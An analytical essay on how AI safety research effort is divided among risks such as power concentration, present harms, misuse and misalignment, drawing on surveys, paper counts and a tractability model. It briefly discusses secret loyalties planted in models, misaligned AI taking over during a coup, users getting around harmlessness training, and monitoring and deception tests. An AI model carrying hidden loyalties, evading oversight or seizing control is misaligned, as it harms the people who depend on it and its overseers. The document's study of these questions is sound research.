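Even people who want more work on power concentration aren't sure what that work should be. Hadshar writes that so few people have tried anything that nobody knows what works. In her forum post, she adds that researchers still disagree about whether to worry more about deliberate power grabs or economic forces, and about whether a company chief or a head of state is more likely to seize power. The second question affects what to do, because stricter government oversight of AI companies makes a takeover by a company harder but could make one by officials easier.

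Research could also do harm. A detailed account of how to seize a country with AI might give someone ideas, and widespread talk of power grabs could lead rivals to strike first. Hadshar recommends work that would be hard to abuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed descriptions of possible coups. Although she ranks the risk among the world's most pressing problems, she advises most people to keep it in mind for now and not work on it directly. By her account, a small field is partly a sensible response to not knowing what to do. But her advice does less to justify having almost nobody work on the preliminary questions, which the Coefficient Giving grantmaker expected to take up much of the first 50 people's time.

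### Whether misalignment has to come first

A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. Hadshar notes that people may be less willing to attempt a coup with AI they don't trust, because it might turn on them. The LessWrong post assumes that researchers have more or less solved the problem of making AI do what its operators want, which its author admits is "a tall ask". If they never solve it, work on who controls AI may not matter, which would be a reason to deal with misalignment first.

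Waiting is also risky, because someone could plant a secret loyalty in a model well before alignment methods are reliable, and laws on military AI take years to pass. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to rely on AI systems to use force and couldn't easily have other people keep those systems in check. If so, preventing coups also protects against misalignment. Some of the work overlaps in any case, since an audit for hidden goals could reveal a loyalty whether it was planted or arose by accident.

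The objection is weakest against gradual disempowerment and races. Companies can replace workers with imperfect AI as long as it is cheap enough. A race is most dangerous while alignment is still unsolved, because racing leaves less time to solve it.

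## The view that harms already happening get too little

Coups and gradual disempowerment are mostly dangers from future AI. Other critics think fears like these draw attention away from people AI is already harming. They point, for example, to a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and to face-analysis software whose error rate varied by race and gender. More recently, lawsuits have accused the chatbot company Character.ai of making addictive companions that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

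Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this view the "distraction argument". Money, talent and attention are limited, so work on unlikely catastrophes may take them away from work on harms that already fall mainly on marginalized groups. They describe the result as "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. The argument depends on whether safety institutions favor extreme scenarios and whether research on present harms loses out as a result.

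### What safety policies and papers leave out

The leading AI companies' safety policies prioritize extreme scenarios. According to Silva, most of these policies have no danger threshold for discrimination. Under such a policy, a company might have to hold back a model that could help make a nerve agent, but wouldn't have to act if the model treated Black applicants for jobs or housing worse than others. Silva names two exceptions: NVIDIA's policy, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

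A company with no threshold for discrimination may still test for bias under other policies. But Silva argues that these thresholds influence which tests people build, and therefore which research gets funded and published.

The evidence about international bodies is less clear. Roytburg and Miller say that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. But according to Silva, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, a much broader range than the company thresholds cover.

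Silva also found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the counting rules. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk doesn't count as mentioning harm to people, even though a catastrophe would harm them, and most papers on social bias are classed as ethics by definition. But the rules can't easily explain why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, because Silva checked every paper for race, whatever its class.

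### What AI researchers said worried them most

Critics who want more work on present harms often cite the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which few AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI preprints between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open for a month from June 20, 2024, and received 4,260 usable responses. The response rate was 7.6%, and about 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

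Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers coded the answers by hand after sorting them with software proved unhelpful. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team refined them into 51 codes. Many people mentioned more than one worry, so each answer could receive up to three codes, and the shares add up to about 137%.

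These are the themes that appeared in at least 3% of answers.

| Theme | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or others | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
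| General societal impacts | Changes to relationships and social norms | 5.2% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from algorithms | 4.5% |
| Privacy | Exposure or exploitation of private information | 4.0% |
| Performance | Errors and unreliable output | 4.0% |
| Regulation | Too much, too little or bad regulation | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under control | 4.0% |
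| Power concentration | Control of AI by a few | 3.9% |
| Inequality | Unequal benefits and harms | 3.8% |
| Black box | Models that nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Overuse | Unnecessary use or overreliance | 3.3% |
| Profit-driven development | Commercial aims ahead of the public interest | 3.2% |
| Irresponsibility | Developers or users avoiding responsibility | 3.0% |
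| Uncritical use | Blind trust in AI | 3.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people use it. They want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Answers to another question partly support their position. From a list of possible negative impacts, the researchers' top three choices were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, the same three that members of the UK public had chosen in an earlier survey.

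However, the four most common themes together account for at most 36% of answers to the open question, so it would be too strong to say that most AI researchers worry mainly about misuse, misinformation and jobs.

These worries are also not all about harms that are already happening. "Malicious use" could mean a phishing email today or an engineered pathogen in ten years. Karanam, who did most of the coding, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific example. One respondent quoted under "jobs" feared "massive unemployment", which is a prediction. The survey is stronger evidence that researchers worry about what people will do with AI than that they worry more about present harms than future ones.

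### What it means that 3% named existential risk

An open question that asks for one worry shows what comes to mind first. This is useful because respondents choose the subject without prompting from the researchers. But the answer doesn't show a person's second-greatest worry, or how likely they think any harm is. Someone who names one harm may still want to guard against others.

The 3.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 96.6% of researchers dismiss existential risk. If it did, 95.5% would also be dismissing bias and 96.1% would be dismissing power concentration. The median answer of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also suggests that many researchers take existential risk seriously.

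The share also depends on which codes count as existential risk. Karanam acknowledges that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Adding "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to the 3.4% gives 12.0%. That is a maximum, because one answer could have several of these codes, and it is too high, because some of the answers concern current systems. One person whose answer was coded under alignment worried about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves people's interests. The share is probably between 3.4% and 12%, which is a minority but not a negligible one, given that the most common theme has 10.6%.

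About half of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't agree. The answers are more than two years old, and researchers who have seen later systems might answer differently.

O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people who chose to answer differ somewhat from AI researchers in general, but it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the 3.4%. The more specialized Delphi panel also ranked false information fifth by severity, so neither survey gives much reason to treat it as a minor concern.

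### Research on AI in everyday use

If present harms get too little research, the shortage should be easiest to see in studies of products people already use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such studies among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities.

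The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where a mistake or manipulation could do serious harm. They credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety or reliability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
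| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behavior, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together, these areas account for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by companies. They also found that research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities, while companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release.

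The 4% figure is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so it is less striking than it looks. Safety and reliability papers make up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Multiplying the paper counts in the table by the safety shares gives about 114 safety papers on the eight areas, out of roughly 670 safety papers, or about one in six. This estimate is rough because a paper could fall under two areas, but it suggests that present harms are more than a negligible part of safety research in this broader sense.

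The totals may also include papers that don't study harm. A paper on using a language model to analyze company accounts would count under finance, which is probably why only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. But a keyword search also misses papers that describe a harm without using the keywords.

Some gaps are large enough that these errors hardly matter. Strauss and colleagues found only 22 papers on how AI systems influence people's behavior, and none dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, the harms at issue in the Character.ai lawsuits. They also found only four papers on the moderation and filtering systems that companies build around their models, although these systems are already widely used.

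Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology focused on existential risk. They give examples of both but don't test how much either contributed. They also describe limited access to data, a cause that is easier to see. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, while outside researchers mostly rely on news reports and small collections of chat logs. Whatever her ideology, a university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier can't easily find out.

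### How broad safety research is

Part of the dispute is about which work people call "safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the field deals with many problems in current systems. They searched two large databases in November 2023 for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", then added influential papers the search had missed. From nearly 2,800 papers, they kept those that aimed to make AI safer in ways not specific to one application.

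The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can cause a model to make mistakes. Other groups covered attacks on models, a lack of monitoring, and robots or software agents that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behavior, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation or medicine, but add that they don't mean to diminish concern about existential risk.

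Their review is good evidence that not everyone who works on AI safety is preoccupied with extinction. It is weaker evidence about research today, because they searched before 2024 and 2025, when 85% of the safety papers in Silva's count were published. They also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place, and included few preprints. Searching for "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on reliability, which Silva puts in a separate class.

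This breadth doesn't fully answer the critics either. A method that makes an image classifier less sensitive to noise may prevent accidents now, but it does little for someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm. Much of the research on that kind of harm is in AI ethics.

### Whether ethics research fills the gap

From 2020 to 2025, the ten conferences in Silva's count accepted 4,226 ethics papers, nearly twice as many as the 2,182 on safety. Anyone who counts only safety papers will therefore miss most of the conference research on present harms.

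The total depends on the definition of safety, but by either count ethics isn't a small field that safety has pushed aside. Roytburg and Miller also counted work on robustness and explanations of AI decisions as safety, and found the fields almost equal in size, with 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. They used keywords and a language model to select papers from a somewhat different set of conferences, and didn't yet have the 2025 papers from two of the largest.

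Critics can answer that the balance is changing quickly. In Silva's count, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by more than three to one up to 2024, but in 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. At the machine learning and language-processing conferences that year, safety papers made up 6.4% of all accepted papers and ethics papers 4.2%.

But ethics research grew alongside safety research. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%. That share would probably have fallen if safety had drawn large numbers of researchers away from ethics. It might have risen without the competition, though, so the figures don't rule out a smaller shift.

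The two fields also have largely separate researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found an even sharper divide in what the papers discuss. About 95% of the 3,536 safety and ethics papers they studied didn't seriously engage with the other field. They had a language model score the papers on this, then checked 272 of the scores by hand.

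The public quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety rarely appears in their research. Only 32 papers completely rejected the other field's view of the problem. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so, for example by arguing that a focus on existential threats obscures harms that AI already causes.

This separation makes a new safety paper less likely to take the place of an ethics paper, because different people would have written them. The fields could still compete for grants, students and government attention, but neither study measured this competition.

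A better objection to citing the size of ethics research is that it is concentrated on a few subjects, so a large total doesn't show that each present harm gets much research. Fairness and discrimination account for 1,778 of the papers in Silva's count (42%), and privacy and surveillance for another 976 (23%). Only 187 are mainly about misinformation and public discourse, and 58 about labor and the people who prepare data for AI. In the University College London survey, about twice as many researchers named misinformation as named bias, yet fairness has more than nine times as many papers as misinformation. Some of the difference probably comes from where people publish, since economists and political scientists who study jobs or propaganda mostly write for journals.

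Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers that ethics researchers call for justice or inclusion without saying how to change a model. This may be true of some of the work, but Silva counted 949 ethics papers on privacy, and much of that work is technical. More than two-thirds of ethics papers use automated metrics.

Some safety research also deals with worries common among AI researchers. Research on red-teaming and safeguards can help stop criminals from using chatbots for fraud as well as for weapons. But these protections can also cause harm. Silva cites papers which found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. These papers appeared as ethics research, so safety researchers who rarely read ethics papers may not know about them.

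### Regulators, courts and product teams

Researchers aren't the only people who work to reduce present harms. Victims can sue, regulators can impose fines, and companies' product teams have a reason to fix faults that annoy customers. A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims to learn from, so preventing it may depend more on research. On this view, a smaller share of research for present harms could be reasonable.

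Strauss and colleagues doubt that these protections are enough. Courts usually act only after someone has suffered, and a lawsuit against one company may not restrain another. After parents and others raised concerns about romantic chatbots, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit role-play with its bots. OpenAI removed limits on making images of real people, despite the risk of deepfakes. These two examples show that companies can relax their rules despite a known danger, though they don't show that lawsuits have no effect.

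Product teams probably do more about harms that could drive customers away. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and they may switch to a competitor. A chatbot that people can't stop using is bad for them but may increase revenue. The published papers fit this pattern. Companies wrote 24 papers on accuracy, nearly as many as universities did, but only six on persuasion, sycophancy and similar behavior. Companies don't publish all their findings, so product teams may also study such behavior privately, but nobody outside can check unpublished results.

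Regulators and courts need research, too. A judge can't easily decide whether a chatbot contributed to a teenager's self-harm if nobody has studied how chatbots affect teenagers. Strauss and colleagues point out that medicines, cars and aircraft have independent testing and mandatory disclosure, which AI mostly lacks. They propose that companies give approved researchers limited access to usage records, with privacy protections and some legal immunity for the companies. If they are right, having regulators and courts is partly a reason to do more research on present harms.

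### Whether larger but rarer harms should come first

The other main reply is that the worst future harms would be far larger than those happening now. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that no other issue will matter once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told Rolling Stone that AI replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

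This reply is based on expected deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to today's AI systems. Counting future generations would raise the total.

Critics object that nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or far smaller. Strauss and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. The comparison would be fair if the probability were tiny, but many AI researchers have put it at several percent. Their estimates may be badly wrong, but that uncertainty is not a good reason to treat the probability as zero.

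Silva objects to defining catastrophe in terms of extinction. Discrimination may never threaten humanity as a whole, so that definition will always rank it low, even when it ruins the lives of one group. This is a good reason not to call discrimination a minor problem, but extinction could still be worse, since it would kill the members of that group as well.

Someone who fully accepts Tegmark's argument would still have little reason to defend the present mix of safety research, because so few of the papers are mainly about catastrophic risks. The size of the worst harms is a reason to do more work that would reduce them, but not to count every safety paper as such work or to prefer all safety papers to research on discrimination.

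## The view that effort should follow tractability and neglectedness, not danger alone

Extra money for research on a terrible risk may be poorly spent if nobody knows how to reduce the risk or if many people already work on it. Some funders and researchers therefore think effort should go wherever more of it would prevent the most harm. On this view, a gap between what experts fear and what researchers study makes sense only if research on the risks that get more attention achieves more, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how much more.

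### Multiplying the three factors

The usual framework for such choices comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing good that achieve most with limited money and time. Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours both use versions of it to choose between problems. It multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

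The percentages cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar does. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem would save 1,000 lives and that each 10% increase in spending solves 1% of it. If the field spends $50 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase, which solves 0.2% of the problem and saves 200 lives. If the field already spends $500 million, the same $1 million saves only 20.

In a comparison of risks, importance means how dangerous each risk is. Surveys measure only how dangerous experts say the risks are, so any error in the experts' judgment carries over into the comparison.

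### How to divide a whole budget

The formula shows where the next dollar would do the most good. Dividing an entire budget also requires an assumption about how quickly the benefits shrink as effort grows. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort removes the same amount of a risk. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then achieves as much as going from 100 to 200.

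Let D be a risk's danger, T its tractability and E the effort it receives. With logarithmic returns, the harm that research prevents grows with D × T × ln E, and one more unit of effort prevents

D × T ÷ E

If this figure is higher for one risk than for another, moving some effort to the first risk prevents more harm in total. The best division is therefore the one that makes the figure equal for every risk, which happens when effort is proportional to D × T:

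best share of effort = D × T ÷ (the sum of D × T over all risks)

Allocating effort according to danger alone is right only if every risk is equally tractable. Otherwise, a risk's ideal gap ratio equals its tractability divided by the danger-weighted average tractability of all risks. A ratio of 0.25 would be correct for a risk a quarter as tractable as that average.

Neglectedness doesn't affect a risk's ideal share of effort, because it describes how much effort the risk gets now, not how much it should get. It matters to a funder who controls only a small part of the total effort. They should look for risks below their ideal share, where an extra dollar does more good.

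Suppose risk A is half as dangerous as risk B but gets four times the effort. That division is best only if A is eight times as tractable as B, because A needs a factor of four to justify the extra effort and a factor of two to make up for the smaller danger. If A is only twice as tractable, the two risks deserve equal effort, and under the present division the next unit of effort would prevent four times as much harm if it went to B instead of A.

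The factor of eight depends on logarithmic returns, as does the idea of matching effort to danger in the first place.

| How fast returns shrink | Effect of doubling the effort on the value of the next unit | Best effort is proportional to | How much more tractable A must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Falls by about 29% | (D × T)² | 4 times |
| Logarithmically | Falls by half | D × T | 8 times |
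| Quickly | Falls by three-quarters | √(D × T) | 32 times |

If returns to extra effort shrink slowly, a risk that is twice as dangerous as another and equally tractable should get four times the effort. If they shrink quickly, it should get only about 1.4 times as much. If they don't shrink at all, the whole budget should go to the risk with the highest danger multiplied by tractability. Nobody has measured how quickly returns shrink in AI safety research, and the rate may well differ between subjects. Some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a minimum size, so spreading money thinly over them would waste it.

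How much effort AI safety funders should put into a risk also depends on how much work other fields already do on it. Suppose two risks are equally dangerous and equally tractable. Safety funders have 100 units of effort to give, and other fields already put 40 units into the first risk. The best total is 70 units for each, so the safety funders should give 30 to the first and 70 to the second. Anyone who counted only safety research would find a gap ratio of 0.6 for the first risk and might call it neglected. Biorisk could be an example, because biosecurity has separate funding.

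### What researchers rate as tractable

The model is of little use without some idea of how tractable each risk is. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Their report, *Expert Survey*, describes the result as the first ranking of its kind.

Of the 515 researchers invited to take the survey, most had written papers it used as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, about half worked at universities, and 84% specialized in machine learning or computer science.

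Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

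This score has no separate factor for neglectedness, but the tractability question partly covers it. An extra $10 million is a much bigger increase for a field of ten people than for a field of a thousand, so respondents who took the question literally were rating tractability and neglectedness together. The score is therefore a better guide to where the next $10 million should go than to what share of all research an area deserves.

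The table lists the five areas with the highest scores, the one with the lowest, and several in between.

| Rank (of 76) | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
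| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests for cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 7 | Tests of several AI agents together | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 51 | Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
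| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis (interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training reaches a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Most of the highest-ranked research areas are ways of finding out what AI systems can do or are doing. The three lowest-ranked areas all concern the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn.

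Several of the areas respondents favored account for very few conference papers. In Silva's count, dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, monitoring, and multi-agent safety together made up less than 3% of safety papers, while interpretability alone made up 34.9%. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, far above taking models apart into features and circuits, so respondents didn't dismiss interpretability as a whole.

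The mismatch is less certain for capability forecasting. Silva counted only six papers on strategy and forecasting combined, but the survey's capability forecasting area includes work on how performance at particular tasks improves with scale. Researchers often publish such work as general machine learning, which Silva's safety class excludes. The count also leaves out company and government reports that include tests for dangerous capabilities.

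O'Brien and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations are underfunded relative to their importance, but they didn't measure the funding for each area. Their evidence includes the ratings and comments from five of the 31 respondents who favored such work. These five said the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent.

### How far to trust the ratings

Between 3 and 16 people rated each area, so the exact order means little. Four people rated the tractability of capability forecasting, but only three rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had rated its importance a neutral 3, capability forecasting would have dropped from first place to a tie for fourth.

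The evidence is better for evaluation in general. Research on detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities ranked sixth, and its sixteen raters largely agreed. The standard error of its importance rating, or roughly how much the average would vary across similar groups of raters, is about 0.15 points. For feature and circuit analysis it is about 0.65 because the seven specialists who rated it disagreed sharply, so that area might rank higher in a larger survey.

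Respondents may also have favored their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had published in these areas and asked them to rate the subjects they knew, but couldn't check for favoritism because the survey was anonymous. Favoritism can't explain all the results, however, because the few people who rated learning theory had also picked it as a subject they knew, and they gave it the lowest scores in the survey.

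The wording probably favored familiar methods that produce quick results. A team can often build a new test and show that it works within two years, whereas a new theory may produce nothing for a decade and then matter a great deal. A better test also counts as measurable progress before it has prevented any harm. It can prevent harm only if a developer or government acts on the results. Nine of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising emphasize evaluation, detection or monitoring rather than removing the causes of harm.

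A tractability rating can depend heavily on how much money is available, as computer security shows. Respondents rated access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain of software and hardware got 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues think such problems need larger programs lasting many years. If so, a low rating may mean that $10 million is too little to start with, not that the problem is hopeless. It could then be reasonable for a small charity to leave these areas alone and for a government to put them first.

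We can't tell from the tractability ratings whether one area is eight times as tractable as another, because a respondent who answers "agree" (4) doesn't expect twice as much progress as one who answers "disagree" (2). The average ratings range only from 2.33 to 4.33, but a scale from 1 to 5 would hide most of the variation even if areas really differed a hundredfold.

Some of the most disputed subjects have no rating. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of the 105 areas because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. They dropped every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, including methods for reducing power concentration. They also dropped tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a prospect that most of the researchers interviewed about it ranked among the most severe and urgent risks. The survey excluded governance research by design.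 It therefore offers no evidence on whether work on discrimination or power concentration would achieve more than another test for dangerous capabilities.

### What the Delphi panel expected mitigation to achieve

The Delphi study provides indirect evidence on some of the missing risks. The panel rated each risk under business as usual and again under a scenario in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. The table shows how much lower the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 was in the second scenario for five leading risks. The last column is calculated from the published figures, some of which are rounded.

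| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%: three from the table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization), plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The panel put every risk at 5% or more even with mitigation.

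Saeri and colleagues warn against treating a larger fall as a sign of greater tractability. A risk that starts at 20% has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%, and experts might also have known of measures already under way against some risks. The study can't separate these explanations from a belief that the risk is easier to reduce.

Dividing each fall by its starting level removes some of the effect of a higher start. The five risks then look fairly similar, with the most responsive falling about one and a half times as much as the least. If the effects of research varied as much across the risks, tractability would justify only modest departures from allocating effort by danger. That is a big assumption, because the panel was judging a whole package of measures, of which research might be a small part. Saeri and colleagues described the package only briefly, so experts may also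 have imagined different measures at different costs.

Competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion, which is surprising for a structural risk that no single company can fix. This may be because the experts had to suppose that every developer and government was already making a reasonable effort. In a race, persuading them all to do so is most of the difficulty.

Power centralization fell the least of the five risks. One panelist called it perhaps the most stubborn, because the organizations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in a model can't resolve this problem, and see it as a matter for competition policy, labor protections and governance. Their argument is a reason to expect little from technical research on power concentration, but not from legal or economic research.

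Even strong evidence that a risk is hard to reduce wouldn't always justify ignoring it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation might call for restricting AI deployment, pausing development or helping society adapt. Each of those options raises its own research questions, so a risk that is intractable for engineers can still deserve attention from others.

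### Research that affects more than one risk

In the model above, each piece of research addresses one risk, but much research affects several. A method that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions might help against both weapons and fraud. If the effects simply add up, a line of research should get effort in proportion to the sum of D × T over every risk it affects.

This view can favor general methods over specialized ones. Suppose two risks are equally dangerous. One line of research reduces only the first risk, with a tractability of 2, and another reduces both, with a tractability of 1.5 for each. The second line should get 60% of the effort, even though the specialized line does more to reduce the first risk.

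The sum can also include negative numbers. If a line of research has a tractability of 2 for one risk but makes an equally dangerous risk worse at half that rate, it deserves only half the effort its benefits alone would suggest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some alignment research reduces one risk but worsens another. They are writing about future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work.

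Their argument builds on the point that a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. Methods that make a system follow its operator's wishes make it less likely to take over on its own, but also more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

They apply this to current methods such as training on human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to build a weapon. Harmlessness training is meant to prevent such misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Developers, or a government that controls them, could also use the same methods to give a safe system harmful goals.

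Corrigibility has a similar problem. A corrigible AI system lets people correct or redirect it, which many safety researchers want because the first attempt at giving a system goals may go wrong. But a system that accepts correction from whoever controls it would also accept correction from a tyrant who controlled it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is inevitable. In principle, developers could align a system with everyone's interests, and it might then refuse to help one group dominate the rest. But the two doubt this would be enough in practice, because people with sufficient access could retrain the system. They acknowledge that the matter is "necessarily speculative" and that they examined only a few techniques. They don't estimate how much any technique adds to the risk of misuse.

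Without such an estimate, the argument can't show that alignment research gets too much effort. Companies would do much of this work for commercial reasons even if safety researchers did not, so one more academic paper may add little to the danger of misuse. It may also add little benefit, since a company might soon have found the method anyway.

Other measures seem less likely to reduce one danger by increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess a system's risks before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. Among technical subjects, they favor robustness, which makes a system's behavior more stable without changing its goals. Even this could backfire if the goals were bad, because a very stable system would be hard to redirect. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey didn't consider robustness especially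 promising, and ranked robustness to small hostile changes in a model's input 65th out of 76.

Some of the areas they favored could also have side effects. One respondent worried that research on forecasting capabilities would help people build more capable AI, which could cancel out the research's safety benefits. Others pointed out that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with surveillance tools, and wanted to keep monitoring out of governments' direct control. A monitoring project could reduce the risk from misaligned agents while helping a government concentrate power.

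### Why people can't simply change subjects

The model also treats effort as if it could move between fields as easily as money. An interpretability researcher who switches to biosecurity has to learn biology and find new collaborators, and may need access to a secure laboratory. Suppose she achieves a quarter as much in her first year as an established specialist would. Even if the next unit of effort in biosecurity prevented four times as much harm, her move would prevent no more harm that year than staying in interpretability, and any gain would come later, as she learned.

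Ideal shares are therefore a better guide for new grants and new students than for mid-career researchers. This limitation matters less in a fast-growing field. The number of safety papers in Silva's count rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, so many researchers had probably chosen their subject recently. Funders could change the mix considerably by influencing newcomers, without asking anyone to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training programs for the skills in shortest supply and cheaper access to advanced models, which outsiders need for some of the most promising work.

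A shortage of skilled researchers can also lower a problem's tractability rating. If only a dozen people understand the problem, an extra $10 million may achieve little for the first two years because there is nobody to hire. The low rating would then result from earlier neglect, and a funder who followed it would keep the field small. This is a particular risk in a field as small as power concentration. A modest amount of exploratory research there would make sense even if the expected results were poor, because it would show whether more research is worthwhile.

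### Priorities without a ranking

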